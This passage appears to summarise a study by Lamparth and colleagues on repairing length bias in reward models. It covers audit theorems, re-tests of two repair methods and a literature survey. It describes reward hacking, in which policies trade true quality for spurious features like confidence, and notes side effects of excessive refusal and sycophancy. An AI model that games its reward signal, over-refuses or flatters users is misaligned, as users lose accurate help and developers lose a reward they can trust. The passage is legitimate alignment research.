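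Developers usually test a repaired reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developers know the true reward of every response in the set.

A version of their construction has three normally distributed features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the repair subtracts length from the proxy. The optimal policy shifts each feature's mean by t times that feature's covariance with the score under the reference policy. Subtracting length therefore changes each feature's mean by −t times its covariance with length. The table uses t = 1 and four different reference policies.

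| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, repair and audit set, so they have the same benchmark scores. Only the reference policy differs, and the audit set contains no information about it.

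The example also suggests a simpler explanation for the rise in confidence. If a policy's longer responses tend to be more hedged, penalising length raises confidence even if the reward model gives confidence no more weight than before.

The theorem applies to audits that use the same responses whichever policy the developers will train. If developers instead sample responses from the reference policy, they can measure these covariances and forecast the outcome by reweighting the samples, as in *CriticHack*. The forecast becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses too rare to appear in the sample. Ranking responses accurately would still not be enough, because doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL penalty.

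A second theorem states that measuring both policies' outputs is enough to identify the outcome, provided developers learn how the true reward and each spurious feature changed. This is almost true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes, but they are hard to measure in practice. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair with at least two reference policies, using either best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. If true reward falls, developers should also try weaker versions of the repair. If one of these beats the original reward model, the repair was too strong. If none does, the repair probably removed something useful.

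### Two published methods under selection

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested the curve-fitting method and the projection method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a length direction from the reward model's internal representation. Five reward models each chose from 64 responses to the same prompt. Across the pooled responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts, the curve-fitting method reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

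Correcting a reward model for length can introduce a length bias where there was none. Suppose one prompt gets responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another gets responses of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length does not affect the score within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four responses rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting that line makes the longer response to each prompt score 0.8 lower than the shorter one.

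The table gives the correlation between score and length within prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of responses chosen after each repair against those chosen before it, where 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Correlation after curve fitting | Correlation after projection | Win rate after curve fitting | Win rate after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
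| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Curve fitting made the selected responses significantly worse for two reward models and better for two others, though all the differences were small. For the AllenAI model, it also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection did better on four of the five reward models but produced the worst result in the table on the AllenAI model.

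Projection almost eliminated the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation between reward and length, but it made the model's choices worse. The model had been scoring longer responses slightly lower, and this tendency may have carried useful information. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation after curve fitting, yet its win rate rose slightly. Even the within-prompt correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a repair helps.

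Three of the paper's authors also developed the projection method, and they used curve fitting with one default setting for all the reward models. The curve-fitting method's developers had also used a single untuned setting but left finer tuning to users, so the comparison does not show how well curve fitting could perform when tuned. The results do show that a fix can pass the test it was designed for and still lead to worse choices.

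### What the survey and the experiment establish

Five of the 30 surveyed works involve a repair that lowered the measured true reward in at least one setting. The evidence for two of these, the curve-fitting and projection methods, comes from the re-test. Another, a 2024 length penalty for direct preference optimisation, reduced the win rate of its summaries from about 56% to 45% in one setting. Twelve other works report an improved policy but do not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 do not isolate the repair's effect on true reward.

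Seventeen works in the survey have evidence about the policy, and it is favourable in 12 of them, so the survey does not show that most repairs fail. But the works lack a check for side effects. None of them measured the confidence of the optimised policy, the feature that changed in Lamparth's own experiment.

The classification also depends on knowing which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it gives no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. By this definition, length is often not spurious, because it carries information about completeness. They respond that anyone who sets out to remove a feature has already declared it spurious. But then the developer decides which features are spurious, and may be wrong.

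Stated confidence raises the same problem. Before the penalty, it predicted which answers were correct with an AUC of 0.72, so it was informative across questions. Calling it spurious would require showing that it is uninformative among different answers to the same question, which the experiment did not test. If it is informative there too, the outcome was overcorrection rather than substitution. The policy became less accurate in either case.

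Results from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts cannot show how often this happens. Larger policies may keep their accuracy under a similar penalty, or develop other side effects. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) trained larger policies, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, under a similar length penalty. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policies' win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive caution, with more refusals. This side effect is almost the opposite of overconfidence, which suggests that developers cannot use one model to predict which side effects to check for in another.

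Lamparth and colleagues also compared length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users whom others had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage endorsement, although the length penalty in their experiment had no clear effect on sycophancy.

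The proposed test would also miss some failures. It covers only the features that developers choose to measure and compares only their averages, so a policy that became more sycophantic about politics and less so about cooking could appear unchanged. A test with best-of-n sampling or a short training run may end before a problem appears.

The most basic limitation is that the test needs a measure of true reward. TriviaQA supplies correct answers, but most conversations have no reference answers, so developers have to rely on human raters or a language model. If those judgments reward length as if it were quality, a fix that removes padding will look like overcorrection.
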